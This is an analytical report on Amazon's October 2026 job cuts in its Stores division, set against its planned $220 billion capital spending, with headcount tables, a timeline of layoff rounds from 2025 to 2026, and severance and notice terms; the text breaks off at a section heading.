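# Amazon's October 2026 job cuts and its $220 billion capital spending plan

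## Amazon's corporate workforce and its main businesses

On 7 October 2026 Amazon, the American online retailer and cloud-computing company, confirmed that it had cut office jobs, mainly in the division that runs its online shops. It cut fewer than 1,000 jobs, after cutting about 30,000 others between October 2025 and January 2026, according to Reuters' *Amazon Makes Fresh Job Cuts, Mainly in Retail Division* (2026). Amazon planned to raise its capital spending to about $220 billion in 2026, from $128 billion in 2025, D'Innocenzio reported for the Associated Press in *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (2026).

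Journalists reported the job cuts and the spending plan together because it seems contradictory for a company to cut office jobs while raising its investment by more than 70%. Free Press Journal's *Amazon Cuts Nearly 1,000 Jobs In India, US, UK* (2026) is typical in describing the cuts as coming "despite" the planned investment. To judge how large the cuts and the spending are, readers need to know what Amazon does, where its profit comes from and how many people work in its offices.

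### What the divisions do

Stores is the division behind Amazon's shopping websites and apps. Its office staff include the engineers who build them, the people who handle customers' complaints and the teams that deal with outside merchants, whom Amazon calls selling partners. Amazon (2026) reported that these merchants accounted for 61% of the units it sold in the second quarter. Their commissions and fees brought in $46.8 billion, compared with $70.4 billion from the goods and digital media that Amazon sells online itself. Bishop (2026) reported in *Amazon confirms job cuts impacting hundreds of employees in retail unit* that customer service, selling partner support and retail engineering were among the teams that lost people in October.

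Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out computing. A bank or a software start-up can pay to use machines in Amazon's data centres instead of buying and housing its own. Amazon lists processing power, storage, databases, analytics and artificial intelligence among the services. Customers pay for what they use, but Amazon has to own or lease the buildings and equipment in advance, so AWS needs far more capital for each dollar of sales than a shopping website does.

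The devices unit makes Kindle e-readers, Echo speakers, Fire tablets, Fire TV and Alexa, the voice assistant on many of these devices. Amazon does not publish the unit's profit or loss. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2024 that the unit had lost more than $25 billion between 2017 and 2021.

Amazon's accounts do not follow these divisions neatly. They have three segments: North America, International and AWS. The first two contain the shops, but also advertising, Prime subscriptions and devices, so nobody outside the company can read off what Stores earns. AWS has a segment to itself. Amazon (2026) gave these figures for the third quarter of 2026, from which the margins and shares follow:

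| Segment | Sales | Operating income | Operating margin | Share of operating income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North America | $112.9 billion | $8.7 billion | 7.7% | 31% |
| International | $43.1 billion | $1.6 billion | 3.7% | 6% |
| AWS | $46.0 billion | $17.8 billion | 38.7% | 63% |

Operating income is profit before interest, tax and gains on investments. AWS made 63% of Amazon's operating income in the quarter on 23% of the company's sales. A single quarter can be unrepresentative because retail profit peaks around Christmas, but AWS's share was similar over the twelve months from October 2025 to September 2026, at 58%, or about $61 billion of about $104 billion.

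AWS has been growing faster than Amazon's North America segment. In the third quarter of 2024, AWS had sales of $27.5 billion and North America had sales of $95.5 billion, according to Amazon (2024). Two years later, AWS's sales had grown by 67% and North America's by 18%. The October cuts fell mainly on the larger, slower-growing side of the company. Operating income in the North America segment was still rising, from $4.8 billion to $8.7 billion in the year to the third quarter of 2026.

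Part of that retail-side profit comes from advertising, mostly from merchants and brands that pay for a prominent place in the shops. Advertising brought in $19.8 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and was growing by 26% a year, faster than any other line outside AWS. Amazon does not disclose its profit on advertising, which is another reason to be careful with claims about what the shops themselves earn.

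### Capital expenditure and operating expense

The $220 billion is capital expenditure, or capex, which is money for assets that last for years. Suppose AWS buys a server for $60,000 and expects to use it for six years. The cash goes out when AWS pays the supplier, but accountants spread the cost over the server's life, deducting $10,000 a year from profit as depreciation.

A salary is an operating expense, a cost of running the business now. If Amazon pays a recruiter $120,000 this year, the full $120,000 generally counts against this year's profit. (The figures for the server and the recruiter are illustrations, not Amazon's own.)

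In the second quarter of 2026, Amazon paid $54.2 billion for property and equipment. The quarter's $173.1 billion of operating expenses did not include that spending directly, but they did include depreciation on purchases from this and earlier years. Today's capital spending will therefore increase depreciation for years to come. Depreciation and amortisation, a line in the cash flow statement that also covers video content and leased assets, rose to $20.0 billion from $15.2 billion a year earlier.

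Job cuts and new data centres affect Amazon's accounts at different speeds. Cutting a job lowers operating expense once the salary stops, though any severance pay raises it first. A data centre requires a lot of cash at the start and reduces profit over the following years as it depreciates. The distinction largely disappears in cash terms, because Amazon has to pay both its employees and its server suppliers.

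Amazon's office payroll is also hard to see in its accounts, which have no separate line for wages. "Technology and infrastructure", at $33.2 billion in the second quarter, combines engineers' pay with the cost of running data centres, including depreciation. "General and administrative", which covers functions such as finance, law and human resources, is closer to a pure office cost. It fell from $3.0 billion to $2.8 billion in a year when sales grew by 20%. But it makes up less than 2% of Amazon's operating expenses, and the pay of many corporate employees is recorded under other lines.

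### Office workers and everyone else

At the end of June 2026, Amazon had 1,595,000 full-time and part-time employees, 3% more than a year earlier. Most of them pick, pack, sort and move goods. The rest are corporate employees, office workers such as engineers, managers, recruiters and support specialists, whom Reuters calls white-collar workers.

The total leaves out temporary staff and contractors, including most drivers of Amazon's vans, who work for outside firms. In October 2026, the month of the Stores cuts, Amazon said it would hire 300,000 seasonal workers in the United States, up from 250,000 the year before (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon delivers disappointing 3Q results and offers cautious outlook for holiday period*). Seasonal hiring barely shows in the headcount, which went from 1,578,000 at the end of September 2025 to 1,576,000 at the end of December.

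Amazon's quarterly results do not separate office staff from warehouse staff, so any figure for corporate employees is an estimate. Press coverage of the first big round of cuts, in October 2025, generally used about 350,000. *Amazon Q3 EPS Tops Estimates by $0.38*, from the stock-commentary site Rallies, put the cuts at about 10% of corporate staff, which implies closer to 300,000 employees before the cuts if it refers to the full 30,000 jobs. Rallies is a weak source, and its 10% may be a rounded version of the same press estimates. A range of 300,000 to 350,000 before the cuts seems fair.

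Subtracting 30,000 leaves between 270,000 and 320,000 corporate employees, assuming Amazon hired no replacements, though it probably hired some. By that estimate, corporate employees make up between a sixth and a fifth of Amazon's workforce. The remaining 1.3 million or so work mainly in warehouses, the delivery network and physical shops.

### Headcount from 2019 to 2026

Amazon doubled in size in two years. The year-end figures come from its annual reports and quarterly results:

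| Date | Employees | Change since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| December 2019 | 798,000 | |
| December 2020 | 1,298,000 | +500,000 |
| December 2021 | 1,608,000 | +310,000 |
| December 2022 | 1,541,000 | −67,000 |
| December 2023 | 1,525,000 | −16,000 |
| December 2024 | 1,556,000 | +31,000 |
| December 2025 | 1,576,000 | +20,000 |
| June 2026 | 1,595,000 | +19,000 |

The jump came with the Covid-19 pandemic. According to Free Press Journal, Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder and executive chairman, told Fox News that Amazon had hired heavily because lockdowns sent more shoppers online. Most of the 810,000 people Amazon added in 2020 and 2021 must have gone into warehouses and delivery, since the increase is more than twice the size of the whole corporate workforce. The number of corporate staff grew too, but the published totals do not show by how much.

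Amazon then cut 27,000 corporate jobs in two rounds. The first began in November 2022 with teams that included devices and books. In January 2023 Andy Jassy, the chief executive, put its total at just over 18,000 jobs, most of them in Stores and human resources. In March he added about 9,000, mainly in AWS (the company's most profitable business), human resources, advertising and Twitch (a live-video site Amazon owns). Until the cuts that began in October 2025, these were the largest corporate job cuts in Amazon's history.

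Since then the total has slowly risen again, and it is now 13,000 below its level at the end of 2021. The 30,000 job cuts of 2025 and 2026 barely show in it. Headcount fell by 3,000 between September 2025 and March 2026 and then rose by 20,000 in a single quarter. Some of those who lost their jobs may have stayed on the payroll for a while, but the main reason is that Amazon has well over a million warehouse workers, so its total workforce can grow even when it cuts many office jobs.

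### Layoffs, attrition and hiring freezes

A company can reduce its workforce in several ways, and headcount alone does not show which it used. In a layoff, the employer cuts jobs for business reasons, such as a reorganisation or a fall in demand, rather than because of employees' conduct or performance. Attrition is the loss of people who resign or retire, though some employers also count dismissals for poor performance. It shrinks the workforce only if the employer leaves some of the vacancies open. In a hiring freeze, the employer stops recruiting, either entirely or only for newly created posts.

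Amazon used attrition, a hiring pause and layoffs in 2022. Its headcount fell by about 99,000 in the second quarter, months before the corporate layoffs began, mostly because it had more warehouse workers than it needed and did not replace all of those who left. In early November it paused additional corporate hiring, while still replacing many of the people who left. The layoffs started later that month. The drop of 67,000 for the year is therefore a poor estimate of how many people Amazon laid off.

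The number of people who leave a company can be lower than the number of job cuts it announces. Companies often count the roles they will eliminate, and some people in those roles find another post in the same company.

### How large the cuts were

The 30,000 job cuts were between 8.6% and 10% of Amazon's corporate workforce, based on estimates of 300,000 to 350,000 employees. On the same estimates, the 27,000 cuts of 2022 and 2023 were between 7.7% and 9%. The 30,000 cuts were 1.9% of all Amazon employees, but that figure is of little use because the cuts fell on office staff.

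Reuters' source said the October 2026 cuts affected fewer than 1,000 jobs. Even 1,000 would be about one-thirtieth of the number cut the preceding autumn and winter, and between 0.3% and 0.4% of the 270,000 to 320,000 corporate employees who remained. The share was certainly higher within Stores, and higher still in the teams that lost people, but Amazon does not publish the number of office workers in each division.

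## The October 2026 cuts in the Stores division

Business Insider first reported the layoffs in Stores. Some laid-off employees contacted Reuters and shared posts from Slack, the messaging service Amazon's staff use. Amazon confirmed the cuts in an emailed statement on the evening of Wednesday 7 October, according to 凤凰网's *亚马逊零售部门裁员数百人，发言人回应称做出了艰难决定* (2026), a Chinese account of the American coverage.

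Many reports carry the next day's date because of the time difference. Hindustan Times' *Amazon layoffs hit India again as company cuts 1,000 jobs globally* (2026) went online at 8:08 am on 8 October in India, which was 7:38 pm on 7 October in Seattle, where Amazon has its headquarters. The Daily Chronicle's later *More Amazon layoffs in Washington state, as 95 workers are cut* (2026), a reprint from The Seattle Times, dates Business Insider's report to 9 October. That cannot be the original date, because Reuters credited Business Insider in a story that ran on 8 October, but it may be the date of an update.

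Amazon confirmed the cuts on the last day of Prime Big Deal Days, a sale for members of Prime, its paid subscription scheme. The sale ran on 6 and 7 October, according to KIRO 7's *Amazon layoffs hit hundreds in retail; Seattle impact unclear* (2026). It is one of the main events of the year for the retail teams. The timing looked odd because a big sale brings more questions from shoppers and merchants to the kind of teams that lost people. Amazon did not explain the timing. The cuts probably did little to disrupt the sale, because engineers prepare for it well in advance and warehouse and delivery workers handle the orders. It is unclear which day employees learned that they had lost their jobs.

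### Which teams lost people

Amazon said only that the cuts were primarily in Stores. The Slack posts pointed to the customer service, selling partner services and retail engineering teams. This list may be incomplete, since it leaves out any team whose members did not post or whose posts never reached a journalist.

Some customer service staff answer shoppers' calls and messages about missing parcels, refunds, faulty goods and locked accounts. Others write the refund rules, plan contact centre staffing or build the centres' software. Reuters described the people who lost their jobs as white-collar workers, which suggests that they worked in planning or software, but the coverage does not confirm this.

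Selling partner services does similar work for outside merchants. Its staff help merchants open accounts, list products and sort out late payments. They also handle appeals from merchants whose accounts Amazon has suspended and who cannot sell there until the dispute is over. Bishop called this work selling partner support, and KIRO 7 called it marketplace support. The News International's *Amazon announces 1,000 corporate job cuts, primarily targeting retail division* (2026) lists marketplace support and selling partner services separately, but these are probably names for the same or overlapping teams.

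Retail engineering writes the software behind the shops, such as search, product pages and the checkout.

A legal notice in Washington, Amazon's home state, listed some of the affected job titles in early November. The people losing their jobs there included software engineers, product managers and other support staff in Stores, according to The Daily Chronicle. 97 Rock's *Amazon Cuts Another 95 Jobs in WA, Including Pasco* (2026) also lists program managers. A product manager decides what a piece of software should do and which features engineers should build first, while a program manager coordinates work across several teams. Many people with these titles manage nobody, so the titles alone are not evidence that Amazon was removing layers of management.

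The Washington cuts also included management jobs in several warehouses, although journalists described the round as office layoffs. 97 Rock's headline mentions "Pasco Warehouse Workers", which could suggest that Amazon was laying off the people who pick and pack orders, but the Daily Chronicle refers only to management roles.

Neither Amazon nor the press has divided the total by team. Customer service may have lost a handful of people or several hundred.

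### The United States, India and the United Kingdom

The Slack posts are also the source for the three countries. Amazon's statement gave no breakdown by country, and the only official figure covers one US state.

Bishop reported in *Filing* (2026) that a notice made public on 3 November, almost a month after Amazon confirmed the cuts, covered about 95 jobs in Washington. Amazon had not filed a notice with the state's Employment Security Department when it confirmed the cuts. 凤凰网 reported that employers must file one when they cut 50 or more jobs in the state, so the lack of a notice could reasonably have suggested that Washington had lost fewer than 50. On 10 October, KIRO 7 still had no number for the Seattle area.

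Amazon cut 67 jobs at its Seattle offices and another 15 held by remote workers. If the total of 95 includes the remote workers, the other 13 jobs were in Bellevue, Redmond, Sumner and Pasco. Bellevue and Redmond are suburbs of Seattle, and Pasco, where Amazon has a warehouse, is in the south-east of the state.

An Amazon spokesperson confirmed to Bishop that these 95 jobs are part of the October cuts. Headlines about "more" layoffs or "another" 95 jobs make it easy to count them twice.

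The cuts were small for the Seattle area. Amazon has roughly 50,000 corporate and technology workers in the Puget Sound region, which includes Seattle and Bellevue, according to the Seattle technology news site GeekWire. Even if all 95 people had worked there, they would have been fewer than one in 500 of those workers. Amazon had cut about 24 times as many jobs in Washington state, 2,303, in October 2025.

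There is no total for the United States. The Washington notice does not cover office staff in other states, and journalists did not get a national count from the Slack posts.

There is no figure for India. Indian newspapers gave the story a lot of attention, and some headlines could mislead a hurried reader. Hindustan Times combined "hit India again" with "1,000 jobs globally", and Free Press Journal put India first in a headline about nearly 1,000 job cuts in three countries. Both numbers are for the whole round. *अमेजन में फिर छंटनी की गाज* (2026), from the Hindi-language daily Amar Ujala, also mentions employees in India among those affected and puts the worldwide total at fewer than 1,000.

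Reuters and KIRO 7 named the United Kingdom among the affected countries, but neither said how many jobs, which cities or which teams the cuts affected there.

### How many jobs Amazon cut

Amazon's own description, "a small number", could mean 200 jobs or 900. The upper limit of 1,000 comes from unnamed sources. Reuters cited one person familiar with the matter, and Business Insider, according to 凤凰网, attributed the same limit to people familiar with the matter. The second report gives the figure some support, though both outlets may have relied on the same person. Bishop and KIRO 7 wrote of "hundreds" of employees, which fits within the limit.

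The number tended to grow as other outlets repeated it. *Amazon to cut nearly 1,000 white-collar jobs across stores division* (Sinkewicz, 2026) used "nearly 1,000" in its headline and "fewer than 1,000" in its summary. Hindustan Times and The News International rounded the figure up to 1,000 in their headlines, although both used "fewer than" or "less than" elsewhere on the page.

By the end of October, reports had turned the upper limit on the Stores cuts, "fewer than 1,000", into an estimate. After Amazon cut about 250 jobs in its devices unit late that month, Kanchwala's *Amazon Lays Off About 250 Employees In Devices & Services Unit* put the earlier retail cuts at "about 1,000", and Prokerala's *Amazon lays off nearly 250 employees from devices and services division* (2026) put them at "nearly 1,000". Amazon seems to have released no figure in the meantime that would justify the change.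 A round of 300 job cuts would be consistent with "fewer than 1,000" but not with "about 1,000".

*Amazon cuts white-collar jobs across Kindle, books and HR units* (Betz, 2026) used the same phrase in December to report fewer than 1,000 job cuts in a separate round, so anyone adding up Amazon's layoffs needs to check which round a figure refers to.

The Washington notice allows a rough estimate of the total. According to GeekWire's figures, the state lost 2,303 jobs in October 2025 and 2,198 in February 2026, together about 15% of the 30,000 jobs cut in the large rounds of that autumn and winter. If Washington's 95 jobs were the same share of the October 2026 cuts, the total would be about 630.

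That estimate depends heavily on the 15%, which comes from much larger rounds across many parts of Amazon. If customer service and seller support have a larger share of their staff outside Washington than other office teams do, Washington's share of the cuts would be lower and the total higher. A 10% share would put the total at 950 jobs. If most of the people who lost their jobs were engineers, who may be more concentrated around Seattle, the total would be lower, at 380 jobs for a 25% share.

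These figures are consistent with what Reuters' source said, but they cannot confirm it. Amazon appears to have cut hundreds of jobs, about 95 of them in Washington, and probably fewer than 1,000 in all. No good evidence supports "nearly 1,000" or "about 1,000".

### Amazon's reason for the cuts

In its statement, Amazon presented the cuts as a reorganisation. It said it keeps reviewing how its teams are organised so that it can develop new things for customers quickly, and that it had changed parts of Stores because it believed "this structure will better enable us to deliver on our priorities". It called the decision to cut jobs difficult and promised to support the people leaving.

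Amazon did not describe the new structure, name its priorities or explain why it needed fewer people. When the Washington notice became public a month later, 97 Rock quoted the same sentence about structure and priorities, with no further explanation from the company.

The statement as reported did not mention AI, costs, weak sales or the $220 billion spending plan. We can infer little about the real cause from this, because the wording is general enough to fit almost any reorganisation, including one that AI had made possible. Amazon has been automating parts of its customer service and seller support.

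The employees who contacted Reuters helped show where the cuts fell. Their Slack posts, as reported in the press, discussed teams and countries but offered no other explanation for the layoffs, so they are not evidence for or against Amazon's reason.

Fox News broadcast an interview with Jeff Bezos on the same Wednesday, and some coverage used it to explain the cuts. The News International presented his remarks about over-hiring in the pandemic as an explanation of Amazon's "ongoing" corporate cuts, but according to 凤凰网 he was talking about the earlier layoffs. He also predicted that AI would make the economy so efficient that many people would choose to work less, leaving companies short of staff. An economy-wide shortage of workers would not explain why Amazon was cutting jobs in Stores that week.

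## The series of cuts from October 2025 to December 2026

Reuters described the October 2026 cuts in Stores as the latest in a series of small reductions that followed a much larger one. Amazon announced the two largest rounds itself and gave a number for each. Most of the numbers for later rounds come from journalists' unnamed sources, and two rounds have no published number.

| Date | Unit | Jobs cut | Who gave the number | Amazon's stated reason |
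|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 October 2025 | Many corporate divisions | About 14,000 | Amazon, in a memo to staff | Less bureaucracy, fewer layers, more resources for its largest projects |
| 28 January 2026 | Many, including retail, AI models and devices | About 16,000 | Amazon, in a memo to staff | Fewer layers and less bureaucracy, in teams that had not finished reorganising in October |
| 3 March 2026 | Robotics | At least 100 | Two people who spoke to Reuters | A regular review of how teams are organised |
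| Mid-May 2026 | Selling Partner Services | Not disclosed | Nobody | A recent review of how teams are organised |
| May to early June 2026 | Various teams, Washington state only | 57 | Amazon, in a notice to the state | Small organisational changes in a few businesses |
| 22 July 2026 | Artificial general intelligence (AGI) | Not disclosed | Nobody | Sharper focus on the AI projects that matter most to customers |
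| 7 October 2026 | Stores | Fewer than 1,000 | One person who spoke to Reuters | A structure better suited to its priorities |
| 28 October 2026 | Devices and services | No more than 250 | One person who spoke to Reuters | Efficiency and a closer fit with its product plans |
| 1 December 2026 | Books, Kindle, Amazon Business, human resources | Fewer than 1,000 | One person who spoke to Reuters | A structure better suited to its priorities |

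Amazon probably made the May cut in Selling Partner Services on the 13th. The Deep Dive's *Amazon Cuts More Jobs in Seller Services as Tech Layoffs Surpass 45,000* placed it on a Wednesday, and Vimal (2026) wrote about it on Friday 15 May. The press seems to have reported no separate round in February, April, August or September. GeekWire dates 2,198 layoffs in Washington state to February, but these were almost certainly part of the round Amazon announced on 28 January.

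### The two large rounds

The first round of cuts was smaller than press reports had suggested. Two weeks before Amazon announced it, Fortune (2025) reported that the company was preparing to cut up to 15% of its human resources staff and that other divisions were likely to follow. The day before the announcement, Reuters reported a plan to cut as many as 30,000 jobs, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). Amazon announced about 14,000 job cuts, then another 16,000 three months later, which brought the total to the number Reuters had reported. Amazon had probably planned both rounds together, at least in outline.

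Beth Galetti, who runs human resources, explained each round in a memo to staff. In the October memo, which Amazon published, she presented the cuts as a continuation of Andy Jassy's work to remove layers of management. She cited AI to explain why a company with strong results was cutting jobs. She called it the most transformative technology since the internet and wrote that it let companies innovate much faster, so Amazon needed to be "organized more leanly" to keep up. She did not write that AI was already doing the work of the people losing their jobs.

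The Philadelphia Inquirer described the cuts as driven partly by Amazon's adoption of AI, while CRN's *Amazon Layoffs* said that Amazon's leaders had not talked about AI's impact on either decision. That is too strong for the October decision, because Galetti gave AI as a reason to have a leaner company. In the same week, Jassy told investors that the reason was culture (Fortune, 2025).

In her January memo, published by Amazon (2026), Galetti repeated the aims of fewer layers, more ownership and less bureaucracy, and explained that some teams had not completed their changes in October. She did not mention AI. Soper and Bishop (2026) called the two rounds together the largest workforce reduction in Amazon's history.

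Fortune reported that the October round mostly affected middle managers, but the figures for Washington state give only limited support for this. More than 600 of the 2,303 people who lost their jobs there were software development engineers, according to CRN's *Amazon Layoffs Hit Managers, Software Engineers, Scientists And Recruiters*. Some of them may have managed others, but GeekWire also found that software engineers lost more jobs than any other group across the various rounds.

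### The smaller rounds of 2026

The robotics unit designs robots and other machines for Amazon's warehouses. Bensinger (2026), in *Amazon cuts more jobs; this time in robotics unit*, reported that Amazon stopped developing one of these robots, the multi-armed Blue Jay, in January, three months after showing it to the public. The cancellation is a plausible reason for the unit's job cuts, but Amazon's spokesperson mentioned only a regular review.

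Amazon gave nearly the same explanation in May for the job cuts in Selling Partner Services. Outlook Business quoted a spokesperson who referred to a review and "a relatively small number of roles".

The 57 job cuts in Washington were even more scattered. They included 16 software engineers, some product managers and marketing staff, and a few directors and senior managers. Amazon told GeekWire that most of the affected businesses had lost fewer than five people each. Some of the 57 may have worked in Selling Partner Services, since the notice covered people Amazon notified throughout May and in early June.

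In July, Amazon cut jobs on one of the teams that build its own large AI models. The team is named after artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical AI that could match people across most kinds of thinking. Amazon was sharply increasing its spending on AI at the time. It told Quartz (2026) that large models remained among its most important work and that it wanted to concentrate on fewer projects.

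On 28 October 2026, a year to the day after the first large round, Amazon cut jobs in devices and services, mainly in software development. Employees learned of the cuts from texts and emails early that morning, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Amazon cuts more jobs, in devices unit, after flurry of product rollouts* (2026), a Reuters report. In one email, Cherie Robinson, a human resources vice president, attributed the cuts to a thorough review of the unit's structure. Amazon had just spent weeks launching Kindles and tablets, and it announced an alarm clock and a photo frame on the day of the cuts. Developers may have had less to do once those products were finished, though Amazon did not offer that explanation.

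The December round coincided with AWS's annual re:Invent conference in Las Vegas. The cuts affected books, Kindle, human resources and Amazon Business, which sells supplies to companies and other organisations. Human Resources Director's *Amazon job cuts hit HR, books and Kindle units in latest layoffs* (2026) cited Reuters' upper limit of 1,000 job cuts. EconoTimes' *Amazon Confirms Corporate Job Cuts During AWS re:Invent* (2026) cited GeekWire's figure of a few hundred, and a spokesperson confirmed "hundreds" in KIRO 7's *Amazon lays off hundreds of corporate employees* (2026).

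Amazon explained the December cuts with almost the same sentence it had used for Stores in October, but replaced "our Stores business" with a vaguer phrase about teams in particular businesses. The two units do such different work that they probably had different reasons for cutting jobs, so the similar wording is weak evidence of why either did.

### What Galetti told staff about further rounds

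In October 2025, Galetti gave a fairly clear warning of the January round. She wrote that Amazon expected to keep hiring in important areas in 2026 while "finding additional places we can remove layers".

In January she wrote that some employees might wonder whether Amazon was starting "a new rhythm" of broad reductions every few months. "That's not our plan", she wrote, but she added that every team would keep reviewing its organisation and would "make adjustments as appropriate".

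The robotics cuts came five weeks later. Amazon then cut jobs in May, June, July, October and December, with three rounds from 7 October to 1 December. Galetti's answer has held up if taken literally, because none of these rounds was broad. The largest was at most a sixteenth the size of January's, and most affected only one unit.

Employees could still reasonably have expected fewer cuts during the rest of 2026. *Amazon cuts more corporate jobs in post-pandemic downsize* (Hallam, 2026) described the January round as completing the reduction that Amazon had begun in 2025. But the memo had also mentioned adjustments, and Amazon cut more jobs in October 2026.

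### How rolling layoffs differ from one large round

Rolling layoffs are small job cuts spread over months instead of one large round. Amazon made two large rounds of cuts, then a series of small ones.

Spreading out cuts lets each team reorganise when it is ready, and lets executives stop if business improves or a team turns out to be short of people. Small rounds also attract less attention. Amazon published a memo for each of its large rounds, but for the small ones it mostly confirmed what reporters already knew. The main disadvantage is that executives can never credibly tell remaining staff that the cuts are over.

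*Layoffs, Job Insecurity, and Survivors' Work Effort* (1992), by Joel Brockner and colleagues, found that survivors, the employees who keep their jobs, worked hardest when they felt moderately insecure. They put in less effort when they felt very safe or very threatened. A single round of cuts might therefore make some people work harder for a while, but repeated rounds could make them feel so threatened that they work less hard.

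Sarah Moore, Leon Grunberg and Edward Greenberg studied repeated layoffs in *Repeated Downsizing Contact* (2004), a survey of employees at a large manufacturer. People with more exposure to layoffs felt less secure, were more likely to want to quit, and reported more depression and health problems. This suggests that the strain builds up and that people do not simply get used to layoffs.

Small cuts can also lead to more resignations than their size would suggest. Charlie Trevor and Anthony Nyberg, in *Keeping Your Headcount When All About You Are Losing Theirs* (2008), found that laying off 1% of a workforce was associated with a rise of about 31% in resignations. If 10 in every 100 employees normally resign each year, that means about three extra resignations for each person laid off. Other problems at companies that lay people off may explain some of this rise. The effect at Amazon could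 also be weaker, because its staff have fewer jobs to move to while other technology companies are making cuts. Microsoft, for instance, announced 4,800 job cuts in summer 2026.

There seems to be no published survey of Amazon employees who kept their jobs. CRN quoted a former employee's LinkedIn post about surviving many rounds before the layoffs "finally reached my team". Employees in several units had little reason to feel safe after surviving one round, because those units were cut more than once. Devices and the AI model team both lost jobs in January 2026 and again later in the year, and the teams serving outside merchants lost people in May and October.

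A series of cuts differs less from one large round than it might seem, because people do not all leave on the day a round is announced. For the October 2025 round, Amazon scheduled departures in Washington state on nine dates between 26 January and 26 May 2026, according to CRN. The first date was two days before Amazon announced the next 16,000 cuts, and the last was after the May cuts in Selling Partner Services. Employees in Seattle could have seen colleagues leave, or learn that they would have to, in every month from January to June.

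The gap between announcement and departure also makes layoffs easy to count twice. TechRepublic's *Amazon Layoffs Hit Thousands Across Multiple States as Fresh Stores Close* (2026) reported that thousands of people had their last day at Amazon on 28 April. LayoffTracker's *Amazon* shows that the company had filed a notice for 32 of those jobs, in Sunnyvale, California, on 29 January, the day after it announced the 16,000 cuts. The April departures also included workers at Amazon's Fresh grocery shops, who should not be counted as corporate employees.

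### How many jobs Amazon has cut in total

Any total depends on how one treats the rounds without a precise number. The table below gives a cautious minimum and a generous maximum.

| Round | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 and January 2026 | 30,000 | 30,000 |
| Robotics, March | 100 | 1,000 |
| Selling Partner Services, May | 0 | 1,000 |
| Washington state, May and June | 57 | 57 |
| AGI, July | 0 | 1,000 |
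| Stores, 7 October | 200 | 1,000 |
| Devices and services, 28 October | 200 | 250 |
| Books, Kindle, Amazon Business and human resources, 1 December | 200 | 1,000 |
| **Total** | **30,757** | **35,307** |

In the low total, "hundreds" counts as 200 and an undisclosed number as zero, which is certainly too low for the July round. The high total includes 1,000 jobs for each round without a known limit. Amazon called both the May and December cuts "relatively small", and Reuters' source put the December cuts below 1,000, so "relatively small" could mean almost 1,000 jobs.

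The total is between about 30,800 and 35,300. The true number is probably in the lower half of that range, since reaching the top would require every uncertain round to be at its upper limit. Reuters later put the Stores cuts at "about 1,000" but cited no new source.

"More than 30,000" is a minimum because the two large rounds alone add up to about that number. It also leaves out any small or scattered cuts that went unreported. The 57 job cuts in Washington became public only because state law required a notice, and Amazon may have made similar cuts elsewhere. The total also depends on the starting date. Reuters' *Exclusive-Amazon's AWS cloud computing unit cuts at least hundreds of jobs* (2025) described a round in July 2025, three months before this series begins.

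Fewer than 30,000 people may have left. Galetti wrote that most affected employees would have 90 days to look for another job at Amazon, and the company has not published how many found one.

### Whether Amazon has fewer corporate employees

Amazon probably has fewer corporate employees than it did in September 2025, but nobody outside the company can confirm this. Richter (2026), in *Despite 4 Years of Mass-Layoffs at Alphabet & Amazon, Headcount Rose*, used company filings to show that Alphabet and Amazon kept hiring through years of layoffs, but those filings do not separate Amazon's corporate employees from its other workers.

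In her October memo, Galetti described the 14,000 as "an overall reduction" after cuts in some areas and hiring in others. Read literally, this is a net figure, so more than 14,000 people could have lost their jobs. But it was a planned figure rather than a count of employees, and in her January memo she described the 16,000 only as the number of roles affected.

Hiring has offset some of the cuts. Matt Garman, the head of AWS, said Amazon planned to hire 11,000 software developers, interns and engineers in 2026, according to People Matters. Even if all of them were permanent corporate hires, they would replace only about a third of the jobs cut, and the real share is lower because interns usually leave after a few months.

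The larger unknown is ordinary turnover, because Amazon doesn't publish how many corporate employees resign or retire each year or how many of them it replaces. If a tenth of 300,000 corporate employees left this way in a year, 30,000 people would leave without any layoffs. The net change in headcount would then depend as much on how many of them Amazon replaced as on the layoffs.

The size of Amazon's corporate workforce before the cuts is uncertain. Estimates of 300,000 and 350,000 employees differ by more than the number of jobs cut in the whole series.

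## Notice, severance and the duty to give reasons

Most Amazon office workers in the United States who lose their jobs stay on the payroll for about three months after hearing the news. Amazon set out its terms in the memos announcing the two large rounds of cuts, and it gave the same 90 days in some of the smaller ones. It does not seem to have published terms for the October 2026 cuts in Stores.

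### From the first message to the last pay cheque

In October 2025, laid-off employees received an email and, shortly afterwards, two texts. Amazon told them in one text to check their email before coming to work, and in the other to call a help desk if they had not received an email about their role, according to NDTV's *Unfortunately, Your Role Is Eliminated*. The texts were meant to stop people travelling to an office where their badges no longer worked. In the email, Beth Galetti said their employment would end after "a non-working period". Anyone already in an office had to ask security for help to leave the building.

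Computer access could end just as quickly. GeekWire quoted an anonymous Reddit user who went for a walk after hearing the news and came back to a locked laptop. The user had kept records of past achievements on it and advised others to save copies of personal files elsewhere.

The employee then remains on full pay and benefits for 90 days, with no work to do, and can apply for other jobs at Amazon. Galetti promised in October 2025 that recruiters would prioritize internal candidates. Anyone who accepts a transfer before their leaving date stays employed, according to the Washington state filing quoted in Dailyfly's *Nearly 2,200 Seattle-area jobs included in latest round of Amazon corporate layoffs*. In January 2026 Amazon offered the 90 days to "most US-based employees" and left the timing in other countries to local rules.

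Amazon also gave about 90 days to people who lost their jobs outside the announced rounds. GeekWire reported 84 such cuts in Washington state, which Amazon said were unrelated to the 14,000 of October 2025. GeekWire's *Amazon lays off 121 workers across corporate and fulfillment jobs* (2026) reports that another 121 people in the state learned in July 2026 that they would lose their jobs. These cuts add at most 205 jobs to the 30,000 or more that Amazon has cut since October 2025. The number may be lower because some of the 121 may have worked on the AGI team, which lost people that month, and 32 worked at a warehouse site.

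Employees who do not find or want another role at Amazon receive severance pay, job-placement help and, where applicable, health insurance benefits. Neither memo included a severance formula. In the 2022 layoffs, Amazon paid one week of base pay for every six months of service, up to a maximum of 20 weeks' pay for ten years or more, according to Fortune (2022). Amazon may have changed the formula since then.

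Federal law does not require severance pay, so most American employers can set their own terms. They often make the money conditional on a promise not to sue.

The 90 days matter especially to foreign employees on H-1B visas, whose right to stay in the US depends on their job. After the job ends, they generally have up to 60 days to find a new employer, change their immigration status or leave the country. US immigration officials usually count from the last day of pay, so the paid period delays the start of those 60 days.

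### Notice in the United States

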